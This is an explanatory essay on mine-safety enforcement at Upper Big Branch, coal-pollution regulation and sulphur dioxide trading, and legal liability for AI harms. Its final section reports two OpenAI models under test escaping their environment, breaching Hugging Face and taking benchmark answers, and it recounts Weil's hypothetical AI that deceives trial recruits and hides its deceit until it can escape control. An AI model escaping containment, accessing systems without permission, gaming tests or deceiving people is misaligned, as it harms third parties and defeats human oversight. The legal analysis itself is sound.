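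Massey could also delay paying fines by contesting them. Its vice-president for safety reportedly looked at one citation and told her staff, "Don't worry, we'll litigate it away." Many other owners contested their fines too, and by 2010 thousands of cases were waiting for the commission that hears appeals. Alpha's later settlement gives an idea of the sums involved. Alpha agreed to pay up to $34.8 million in penalties owed to MSHA, of which $10.8 million arose from the investigation of the explosion and up to $24 million was for other penalties.

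Delay also helped owners avoid orders to remove miners. In 1977 Congress gave MSHA the power to declare that a mine had a pattern of violations. If inspectors found a serious violation in the 90 days after a declaration, they had to order miners out of the affected area. But MSHA counted only violations that had become final, so an owner could keep a violation out of the count by appealing it. MSHA did not declare a pattern at any mine until April 2011, a year after the explosion.

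From 2007, MSHA sent some mine owners warnings that they might have a pattern of violations. Massey mines received four of the first 20 letters. MSHA dropped each mine from the list once its violation rate fell, even if the improvement was temporary. An error in MSHA's computer program once kept Upper Big Branch from receiving a warning. Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014) notes that MSHA later abolished the warning stage.

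The 48 closure orders are harder to explain, since closures in the 1970s seem to have worked better than fines. Each order covered only part of the mine and ended when the company corrected the hazard. Massey could therefore accept occasional closures, much as it accepted fines, and continue to mine in the same way. A pattern declaration would have made closures much more frequent.

### Failures at MSHA and in West Virginia

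MSHA's internal review found that the local office had failed to send headquarters eight violations that met the criteria for review as flagrant. The maximum fine for eight flagrant violations is $1.76 million, more than the agency had proposed for all 684 violations. Inspectors also skipped parts of the mine, including some that the explosion later passed through. In the four months before the explosion, the company's official books contained hundreds of entries showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected, but inspectors made little use of them.

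One reason was inexperience, as MSHA had lost many inspectors before 2006 and was still training their replacements. The lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had 13 to 52 months of experience with the agency. One long-serving official told McAteer's panel that "Massey trains our inspectors better than we do", meaning that the company's constant arguments had made inspectors reluctant to be tough.

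MSHA also lost track of a known danger. Methane had burst from the mine floor in 2003 and 2004, and the agency's engineers had recommended precautions, but the local office did not make the company adopt them. By 2009 the officials who knew about the gas had left, and the ventilation department had no copy of the engineers' reports.

Inspectors often judged rock dust by eye, although studies had shown that this was unreliable. When they took samples, the laboratory needed two to three weeks to report results, and by then the miners had moved on. Government researchers had spent more than 20 years developing a portable meter that gave an immediate reading, but no company was selling it.

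MSHA's internal review found no evidence that the agency's failings caused the explosion. McAteer and colleagues concluded that the agency had "failed its duty as the watchdog for coal miners". Their judgement is more convincing, even though Massey created the hazards. MSHA staff wrote the internal review, although none had current enforcement duties in the mine's district, and even they found that the agency had missed several chances to discover the dust or force the company to act. Both reviews rejected Massey's claim that MSHA had imposed a bad ventilation plan.

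State inspectors did no better. They cited more than 330 violations in 2009 and early 2010 and assessed $154,600 in penalties, an average of less than $500 per violation. West Virginia had 52 general inspectors for 261 underground mines.

The state's courts were not an obvious alternative. In 2002 a jury awarded $50 million against Massey in a contract dispute. Two years later Blankenship spent more than $3 million of his own money to replace a justice on the state's highest court, and the new justice cast the deciding vote to overturn the award. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ordered the state court to hear the case again without that justice. The dispute had nothing to do with safety, but it fits Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that a large damages award can make it worthwhile for a company to influence a court. Blankenship's campaign spending was legal, so a search for bribes would not have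 found it.

### Who paid for the explosion

After its investigation, MSHA cited the company for 369 violations, 12 of which contributed to the explosion. It fined the company $10.8 million, the agency's largest fine ever and about eight times what it had proposed for the 684 earlier violations.

In December 2011 Alpha reached an agreement with federal prosecutors, who agreed not to charge the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alpha Natural Resources Inc. and Department of Justice Reach $209 Million Agreement* lists the terms:

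- At least $80 million for safety improvements at Alpha's underground mines
- $48 million for research on mine safety
- $46.5 million in restitution, or $1.5 million for each dead miner's family and each of two injured people
- Up to $34.8 million in penalties owed to MSHA

At $6.5 million a life, a common figure in economic studies, the 29 deaths were a loss of $188.5 million. The agreement cost slightly more than that, but Alpha spent $80 million of it on its own mines, and the other payments cover about two thirds of the loss. These totals leave out any private settlements with the families.

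Even a bill of the right size may have come too late to affect the people who ran the mine. Alpha bought Massey in June 2011, six months before the agreement. Alpha may have paid less because it expected such a bill, which would have left Massey's shareholders with part of the cost, but the managers had already earned their pay by producing coal.

Prosecutors also charged Blankenship personally. He had received daily reports of the mine's violations, and employees had told him that understaffing was a main cause. Massey then cut staff at the mine less than two months before the explosion. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards. It did not have to decide whether he had caused the explosion. The offence was a misdemeanour, and the judge imposed the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. According to PBS's *Ex-coal chief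 gets one year prison term for mine explosion* (2016), the jury cleared him of two felony charges that concerned lying to investors. The law therefore treated misleading shareholders as a more serious crime than conspiring to break mine safety rules.

Blankenship argued on appeal that the jury should not have been allowed to convict him for recklessness. The Fourth Circuit ruled in 2017 that reckless disregard for whether an act would break a safety standard counts as a wilful violation. This makes it easier to convict an executive who pushes for production and avoids asking how his managers achieve it. Judge James Wynn wrote that personal criminal liability was needed because fines did not deter large companies, according to *Appeals court affirms conviction of coal CEO in deadly blast* in The Day.

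Prosecutors had failed to give Blankenship documents that could have helped his defence, and in 2019 a magistrate judge recommended throwing out his conviction. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reports that a district judge let the conviction stand because most of the helpful information had come out at the trial. An appeals court upheld that decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2022.

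Engineering News' *Former coal baron Blankenship's conviction upheld on appeal* describes Blankenship as the first chief of a major energy company to be jailed for a workplace crime. Such a rare punishment might frighten other executives, but one case cannot show whether it made them run safer mines.

### Other mines after a disaster

*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* provides better evidence about how disasters affect other mines. It uses quarterly records from 2000 to 2014, a period with five disasters, including Upper Big Branch. It compares each mine with itself before and after a disaster elsewhere in its state, after removing changes common to all mines. It leaves out the five mines where the disasters happened, because physical damage could have changed their output and safety.

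Accidents at other mines in the state fell by between 18 per cent for less severe ones and 80 per cent for deaths. Output per hour also fell, and the number of managers was 41 per cent higher in separate census data. MSHA does not seem to have caused these changes, because the economists found no increase in its inspections of those mines. After a single miner's death, MSHA inspected that mine more often, but severe accidents there did not clearly fall.

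Owners may have feared lawsuits and prosecution, or a disaster may have reminded them how dangerous their mines were. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The fall in deaths is also uncertain, because the five disasters occurred in only four states and other accidents killed about 15 underground miners a year nationwide.

The estimate that the lost output cost 2.51 times the value of the added safety assumes that a life is worth $6.5 million. On that assumption, for each hour worked, the reduction in deaths was worth $1.69 and the reduction in less serious accidents was worth 24 cents, while hiring enough extra labour to replace the lost coal would have cost $4.84. These figures come from the January 2018 revision. In an earlier draft, the estimated reductions in accidents were 17 to 83 per cent and the cost was 2.7 times the benefit.

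The conclusion depends on the value assigned to a life, which would have to be about $17.7 million for the benefits to equal the costs. It also leaves out black lung, which better ventilation might reduce. An average across many precautions does not show that each one cost too much. Replacing worn bits and missing nozzles at Upper Big Branch, for example, would have cost very little compared with the value of 29 lives.

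### Putting safety records in financial reports

In July 2010, three months after the explosion, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. One section required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include the safety records of any American mines they operate. For each mine, their quarterly and annual reports must list serious violations, proposed fines, deaths and pending appeals. American companies also have four business days to report an imminent danger order, which closes an area at once. They must report the order even if MSHA has already withdrawn it.

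MSHA already published these records on its website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this overlap to test whether it matters where information appears. They compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

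effect = (change at mines covered by the rule) − (change at other mines)

Suppose injuries per hour fell by 20 per cent at the covered mines and 7 per cent at the others. The method would attribute 13 percentage points of the fall at the covered mines to the rule and the other 7 to whatever affected all mines.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the comparison mines, while productivity fell by 0.9 per cent. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the researchers measured citations per hour of inspection, so the fall in citations does not simply reflect shorter inspections.

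Investors could already find the violations on MSHA's website, but they had to look them up and interpret them, whereas many fund managers read SEC filings routinely. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in a filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. The share price also typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more. For a company worth $8.5 billion, that difference is $119 million, more than 500 times the maximum fine for a flagrant violation.

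The size of the share-price effect is less certain than its direction. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found an average fall of 0.39 per cent after such a disclosure. That is a different measure, but the fall would still be worth $33 million for a company of the same size.

The disclosure rule came soon after the explosion, which makes it harder to credit the rule with the whole improvement. Upper Big Branch belonged to a large listed company, so the explosion may have alarmed other listed companies more than private owners. If so, the listed companies' mines would have improved faster even without the rule. The reactions of funds and share prices to individual filings are still good evidence that disclosure had some effect, because they followed particular orders rather than the explosion.

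Companies might also have responded by reporting fewer of their injuries, as Massey had done before the rule existed. But citations fell by a similar proportion, and companies have less control over those because inspectors write them. So fuller disclosure probably did make mines somewhat safer, and it reduced output much less than the response to a nearby disaster did. The study's injury figure does not show whether the rule prevented deaths, though, and preventing deaths accounted for most of the estimated benefit after a disaster.

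## Coal smoke: bans, emission limits and pollution markets

Burning coal has killed far more people than mining it. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fine particles from American coal plants killed about 460,000 people aged 65 or over between 1999 and 2020. Accidents in American coal mines killed fewer than 600 people in those years. Governments have tried banning smoke, limiting what new plants emit, and selling or giving out a fixed number of permits to pollute. By 2020, yearly deaths from American coal plants had fallen by more than 95 per cent, but since 2025 the Trump administration has repealed some of the limits and ordered old plants to stay open.

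### Many chimneys and many victims

Smoke from hundreds of chimneys mixes in the air and can travel hundreds of miles, so the people who breathe it seldom know whose smoke it is. Unlike miners, they have no contract with the owners and cannot bargain with them.

Families of people killed by smoke would also lose in court. Suppose smoke raises a city's deaths from 100 a week to 103. Nobody can tell which three deaths smoke caused, because a heart attack brought on by smoke looks like any other. A court usually requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the death, and the chance that smoke caused any one of the 103 is only about 3%. Every family would therefore lose, even if one company owned all the chimneys.

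The three extra deaths show up only in statistics, and even there they are hard to prove. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults* explains that pollution often rises because of changes in the weather, which can also kill people. Richer people, who tend to be healthier anyway, can also move to places with cleaner air. According to *Particulate matter air pollution*, a medical review, researchers could not properly separate these influences until the late twentieth century.

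### The London smog and the 1956 Act

In December 1952, cold, still air settled over London, and a layer of warmer air above it trapped the coal smoke. *COVID-19 and Air Pollution* describes how home fires and power stations were burning more coal than usual because of the cold. The smog lasted five days. Officials at first estimated the death toll at about 4,000 by comparing deaths with those in a normal December.

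Deaths stayed high for the next two months, and the government blamed influenza. Michelle Bell and Devra Davis re-examined the records in 2001 and concluded that influenza could explain only a small part of the excess. The usual estimate, which includes deaths in the months after the smog, is now about 12,000. Smoke can kill people weeks later, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth, though counting over a longer period leaves more room for error in estimating normal winter deaths.

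Ministers initially saw no need for a new law. Coal fires were popular, and replacing millions of them would be expensive. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, privately told colleagues they could not do very much but could appear busy, and suggested a committee. The committee, chaired by the engineer Hugh Beaver, recommended strong legislation in 1954. The government promised its own bill only after a Conservative backbencher, Gerald Nabarro, introduced one.

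The Clean Air Act of 1956 banned dark smoke from chimneys, with some exceptions, and let local councils create zones where households could burn only smokeless fuel. The Act did not require proof that a particular chimney had harmed anyone, nor did it make polluters pay for the harm. Public funds covered at least 70 per cent of the cost of converting a fireplace, which was sensible when most polluters were also victims.

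London's air became much cleaner, but the Clean Air Act of 1956 was only partly responsible. Smoke had begun to decline before the Act, and many families would have switched to gas or electric heating anyway for convenience. The Act also did little about sulphur dioxide, an invisible gas from burning coal, and another smog killed several hundred Londoners in 1962.

### Strict limits for new plants only

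The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national standards for air quality. The EPA also limited how much sulphur dioxide a new coal plant could emit for each unit of fuel. Existing plants were exempt from that limit, and the states decided what those plants had to do, as long as the local air met the national standards.

Many utilities met the local standard by building taller chimneys. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that utilities put up more than 400 tall stacks, many of them over 500 feet high. The stacks carried the gas away from nearby towns, but it came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles downwind, harming people and forests in other states.

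Congress exempted old plants partly because adding equipment to them is expensive and partly because it expected them to close soon. But the exemption gave their owners a reason to keep them running. The made-up costs below, in cents per kilowatt-hour, include the cost of building the new plant.

| Rule | Old plant | New plant | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3.0 | 2.8 | Build the new plant |
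| Same limit for both | 3.8 | 3.4 | Build the new plant |
| Limit for new plants only | 3.0 | 3.4 | Keep the old plant |

The utility replaces the old plant if the limit covers both plants or neither. It keeps the old plant only if the limit covers the new one and exempts the old one. A strict rule for new plants can therefore leave the air dirtier for years than a weaker rule that covers every plant.

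An old plant was supposed to lose its exemption if the owner made a major change that increased its pollution. Routine maintenance did not count, so owners had an incentive to describe large rebuilding projects as maintenance. In 1999 the federal government sued several utilities for doing this. One of them, American Electric Power, agreed in 2007 to spend more than $4 billion on pollution controls.

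It is hard to know how many plants stayed open because of the exemption. A plant is cheap to run once its construction costs are paid off, and electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1970s, so utilities needed fewer new plants anyway. But when Congress returned to the problem in 1990, it could still list 263 highly polluting coal-fired units, almost all east of the Mississippi.

### How the sulphur dioxide market worked

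The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act put old and new plants under a single limit to cut yearly emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The programme covered the 263 dirtiest units from 1995 and about 3,200 from 2000, with a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year for power plants.

The government gave utilities permits, each allowing one ton of sulphur dioxide. At the end of the year a utility had to have a permit for every ton it had emitted. It could sell spare permits or save them for later years.

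Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons a year and the government wants to halve the total. Plant A can buy low-sulphur coal and cut up to 8,000 tons at $200 a ton. Plant B needs new equipment to cut its emissions, at a cost of $800 a ton. Each plant gets 5,000 permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. Without trading, each plant has to cut 5,000 tons. With trading, A cuts 8,000 tons and sells its 3,000 spare permits to B at, say, $500 each.

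| | Plant A | Plant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Cost of cuts with trading | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Permits sold or bought | −$1.5 million | +$1.5 million | $0 |
| Final cost with trading | $0.1 million | $3.1 million | $3.2 million |
| Emissions with trading | 2,000 tons | 8,000 tons | 10,000 tons |

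Both plants save $0.9 million, and total emissions are the same as without trading. The regulator does not need to know which plant can cut emissions most cheaply, because the owners find out when they compare their costs with the price of a permit.

A utility that emitted more than its permits allowed had to pay $2,000 for each extra ton, and monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously. For most of the first decade, permits cost only a few hundred dollars a ton, so buying them was cheaper than paying the penalty, and nearly every utility complied. The fines at Upper Big Branch averaged about as much per violation, but an inspector had to find each violation, and Massey could contest the fine for years.

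Giving the permits away made the law easier to pass. Utilities would have fought an auction, and legislators could use free permits to win support. Congress also protected companies that mined high-sulphur coal by encouraging the early use of scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust. Encouraging scrubbers may have kept costs higher than necessary. The bill passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11.

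### Costs and benefits

Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell 36 per cent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal plants generated 25 per cent more electricity. Emissions reached the long-term goal in 2007 and had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010.

The programme cost much less than analysts had forecast. Schmalensee and Stavins put the cost at between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, and report that trading saved between 15 and 90 per cent compared with ordinary regulation. The range is wide because the saving depends on which rules Congress would have chosen instead. A law requiring a scrubber at every plant would have been very expensive, while the cost of a flexible emission limit would have been closer to that of trading.

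Part of the saving was luck. When the government stopped setting railway freight rates around 1980, the cost of moving low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. Some plants would have switched to this coal without any new law, and emissions were already falling before 1995. About a third of the early reduction in emissions came from cheaper rail transport and two thirds from the permit programme.

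Congress wanted to stop acid rain, but lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected, and the law's main benefit was fewer deaths. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles in the air, and the evidence that these particles kill people accumulated only after the law had passed. Some forecasts in 1990 predicted that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, with more than 95 per cent coming from better health. The lowest of these estimates is about 30 times the highest estimate of costs.

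Such a large gap between the harm done by another ton and the cost of removing it means the cap was too loose. A permit's price reflects only the cost of removal. By the late 1990s officials knew that cuts were cheap and the particles were deadly, but the 1990 law gave EPA no power to lower the cap.

### How the market collapsed

President George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter cap in 2002 and did not get it. In 2005 EPA tried to get the same result with a rule requiring plants in many eastern states to hand over three permits for each ton instead of one. Utilities could save old permits for the new system, so the price of a permit rose from $273 at the 2004 auction to a peak of more than $1,200 in 2005.

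North Carolina and others sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent pollution that stops another state from meeting air quality standards, and a national market cannot guarantee that, because a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy permits from a plant in Texas and keep polluting. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 11 July 2008, and the price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. EPA's replacement rule, issued in 2011, set limits for each state and allowed little trading between them. Permits sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

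The collapse did not bring the pollution back, because the state limits replaced the national cap. But it hurt utilities that had invested in clean equipment expecting to sell their spare permits. Trading also lost its political support. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a similar market for carbon dioxide. Only 4 per cent of Republicans voted for it, although their party had championed the sulphur market. Opponents called it "cap-and-tax", and the Senate dropped it the next year.

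### Counting deaths from coal plants

Henneman and colleagues estimated how many deaths each of 480 American coal plants caused. They used a computer model of the wind to follow sulphur dioxide from each plant and calculate the concentration of the resulting particles in every postal district. They then compared these concentrations with the records of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. The records covered 32.5 million deaths from 1999 to 2016.

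After adjusting for differences between people and places, they found that the death rate rose by about 1.25 per cent for each extra microgram of coal particles per cubic metre of air. The share of deaths caused by coal in a district with x micrograms is therefore

share = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.0125^x

At 4 micrograms, the share is 4.8 per cent of deaths. Some districts exceeded that level every year until 2008. The districts' total is more than 43,000 deaths a year from 1999 to 2007 and 1,600 in 2020.

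The total of 460,000 depends heavily on how dangerous coal particles are. Henneman and colleagues found them about twice as dangerous as fine particles in general. If they are only equally dangerous, the total falls to between 200,000 and 240,000. A different adjustment of the pollution model raises the total to 790,000. The published range of 420,000 to 500,000 covers only statistical error, so it understates the uncertainty.

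Another difference between polluted and clean districts could also explain part of the result, even if its influence were not very strong. But the researchers also looked at changes within each district and found that death rates fell more where coal pollution fell more. Permanent differences, such as one district always having been poorer than another, can't explain that pattern.

The deaths were concentrated among a minority of plants. Ten plants each caused more than 5,000 deaths, and plants responsible for half of the sulphur dioxide caused 91 per cent of the deaths, mainly because they were close to large populations. In practice, trading did not create serious local concentrations of pollution, but because a permit covered one ton anywhere, it gave no extra reward for cleaning up the deadliest plants. Economists have suggested making plants use more permits per ton where the pollution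 does more damage.

Scrubbers, plant closures and cheap natural gas all contributed to the decline. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, the model's estimate fell from 640 deaths a year to 80 after the owners installed scrubbers in 2009 and 2010. The figure of 1,600 deaths in 2020 excludes everyone under 65. *Exploring Regional Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Exposure Reduction Pathways* puts early deaths from fine particles at about 10,000 a year for all American electricity generation.

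### What plants paid for the damage

American coal plants generated about 2 trillion kilowatt-hours a year in the early 2000s. Valuing each of the 43,000 yearly deaths at $6.5 million, the figure used earlier for miners, puts the damage at about $280 billion a year, or 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than American households paid for electricity at the time. The International Monetary Fund's estimate of $5.50 per gigajoule of coal implies about 6 cents.

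The plants paid for very little of this damage. Buying a permit for every ton at the 2004 auction price would have cost them about 0.14 cents per kilowatt-hour, but they got most of the permits free. Cutting emissions cost at most another 0.1 cents. Together, these costs come to about a quarter of a cent, or 4 per cent of the lower damage estimate.

The payments would equal the damage only if each death were valued at about $110,000. Many of the victims were old and may have lost only a few years of life, which could justify a value below $6.5 million, but not one that low. The sulphur dioxide programme saved many lives by limiting total pollution, but it never came close to making plants pay for the damage from the pollution that remained. The same calculation for 2020 gives lower damage, about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, mostly because the plants still open were much cleaner.

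### The rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2012 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic pollution from coal and oil plants, and in 2024 it tightened the limits. The 2024 rule would have cut mercury from plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, by 70 per cent, and toxic metals such as lead and arsenic from all coal plants by 67 per cent (The New Lede, *EPA repeals Biden-era coal rules aimed at limiting brain-harming pollution*, 2026). It also required plants to monitor their soot continuously (Hart-Curran, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, 2026).

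President Trump exempted some plants from the rule in April 2025, before it had taken effect. The Clean Air Act lets a president do this for up to two years if the necessary technology is not available and national security requires it. He added more plants in July, and the White House's *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Further Promote American Energy* called the controls unattainable. The exemptions covered nearly a third of the country's coal plants, according to *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (Mealey's, 2026).

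In February 2026 EPA repealed the 2024 changes for every plant and returned to the 2012 limits, a change it expects to save $670 million (EPA, 2026). The government then asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit against the exemptions, arguing that the requirements they covered no longer existed. Dropping the monitoring requirement could matter as much as loosening the limits, since continuous measurement was one of the main reasons utilities obeyed the sulphur dioxide law.

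EPA went further with greenhouse gases. In September 2026 it repealed most of the 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. EPA (2026) puts the savings from the repeal at up to $310 billion. It argues that any harm to public health is "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" to blame on American power plants, and that the climate would hardly change even if their emissions stopped. But this argument could excuse every contributor to a shared harm, since no single chimney made much difference to the London smog either. In October, 21 states sued to restore the limits (Sorg, 2026, *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*).

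The Energy Department has also used emergency powers to keep coal plants open past their owners' planned closing dates. It issued its first order for the 64-year-old J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan in May 2025. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the department had exceeded its authority. The court said the department's definition of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department asked for a rehearing and issued a seventh order for the plant in November.

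Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner of the Campbell coal plant has spent more than $300 million keeping it open. That is about $560,000 a day, close to the $600,000 that environmental groups say the order costs families in the Midwest. Daly (2026) reports in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that the groups also say the plant has never been needed to prevent a blackout.

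The Department of Energy has a better case in Florida, where it ordered a coal unit in Orlando to stay available from December 2026 to February 2027. Its *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) reports that the unit generated 66,230 megawatt-hours during a week of winter storms in early 2026, an average of nearly 400 megawatts. That shows the unit was useful, but not that there would have been blackouts without it. The department also says that more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025.

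These orders could cause deaths as well as cost money. *Emissions Reductions at Coal Power Plants Continue to Offer Routes*, a study of how counties could meet the current standard for fine particles, assumes that future cuts in sulphur dioxide will come from closing plants rather than fitting more scrubbers. If that is right, keeping an old plant open delays the cuts and exposes people downwind to its pollution for longer.

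## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

New Vision's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 two OpenAI models under test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under American law, OpenAI would probably have to compensate Hugging Face only if it had been careless. The European Union's new product liability law would not cover the breach. Some lawyers want developers to pay even when they have been careful, and to pay extra when an accident could easily have been much worse. But the worst accidents could cost more than any developer or insurer can pay.

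### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own models had breached Hugging Face, which by then had contacted the FBI, according to press reports cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other services. The known loss was small, because the models took only the answers to a benchmark, a standard test of AI abilities. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action for now (*When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

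A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI instead. LASST alleges that OpenAI had disabled safeguards on its agents and given them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court order against future breaches, not compensation for Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

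A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The plaintiff still has to prove the case. In its suit against OpenAI, LASST relies on the state's hacking law, which covers people who access a computer "knowingly and without permission". It alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. This will be hard to prove if, as New Vision reports, the developers had not anticipated the escape.

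### Negligence and defective products in American law

To win a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a developer that runs the standard tests is unlikely to lose such a case, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. He points out that after a road accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, they would probably not ask whether a company should have trained such a capable model.

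Following industry custom is not a complete defence, though. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. The ruling helps victims who can name a cheap precaution that a whole industry neglects, but not when nobody knows a reliable way to make a model safe, which is the situation that worries Weil. The Hugging Face breach is probably closer to the tugboat case, since isolating a dangerous test is a familiar precaution. Even so, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

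Under product liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. For a faulty design, many courts want evidence that a safer design was practical, which makes the rule resemble negligence. Most AI cases so far concern chatbots and people who harmed themselves or others. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, treating the app as a product and declining, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

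The largest group of cases is in California, where a San Francisco court in February 2026 coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced users' delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In one suit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge ruled only that the state cases would not resolve every claim, and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

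OpenAI has also been sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also raises a free-speech defence, which the widow of one victim disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

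State governments do not have to show that a particular conversation caused a particular death. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for falsely claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits also cite the Hugging Face breach, and that Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

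### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product has to pay for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data, even if it was not careless. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either one if it seems likely, and the company then has to disprove it. A company can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

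The directive would not help Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes data used for business. It also does not apply to products their makers have not yet put on the market, so it does not cover harm from internal tests.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, so a business in Hugging Face's position has to rely on each country's negligence law.

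The table shows how the breach would fare under the different rules.

| Rule | What the case turns on | Would OpenAI pay Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and whether the court allows a claim for financial loss | Possibly |
| US product liability | Whether OpenAI had supplied a defective product | Probably not, because it was still testing the models |
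| California's hacking law | Whether OpenAI knowingly caused the access | Only if its staff knew or were wilfully blind |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Whether a court counts AI testing as abnormally dangerous | If so, yes, however careful it was |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Whether a marketed product harmed an individual | No |

Whichever rule applied, ordinary compensation would cover only the actual loss, and a few stolen test answers are not worth much.

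### Weil's case for charging for near misses

Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with dynamite is strictly liable for any resulting harm. The law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way, and Porcaro made a similar argument after the OpenAI breaches. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate rule if reasonable care cannot remove the danger.

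Strict liability would make a developer consider whether to release a model at all, as well as how carefully to test it. But it does not solve the problem of damages too large for the developer to pay. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way gains nothing by making the disaster smaller.

Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one was possible. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, struggles to recruit people honestly, and tricks them into taking part. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. Their injuries are small compared with the harm a more cunning system might cause if it hid its deceit until it could escape human control. The court would therefore make the company pay for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

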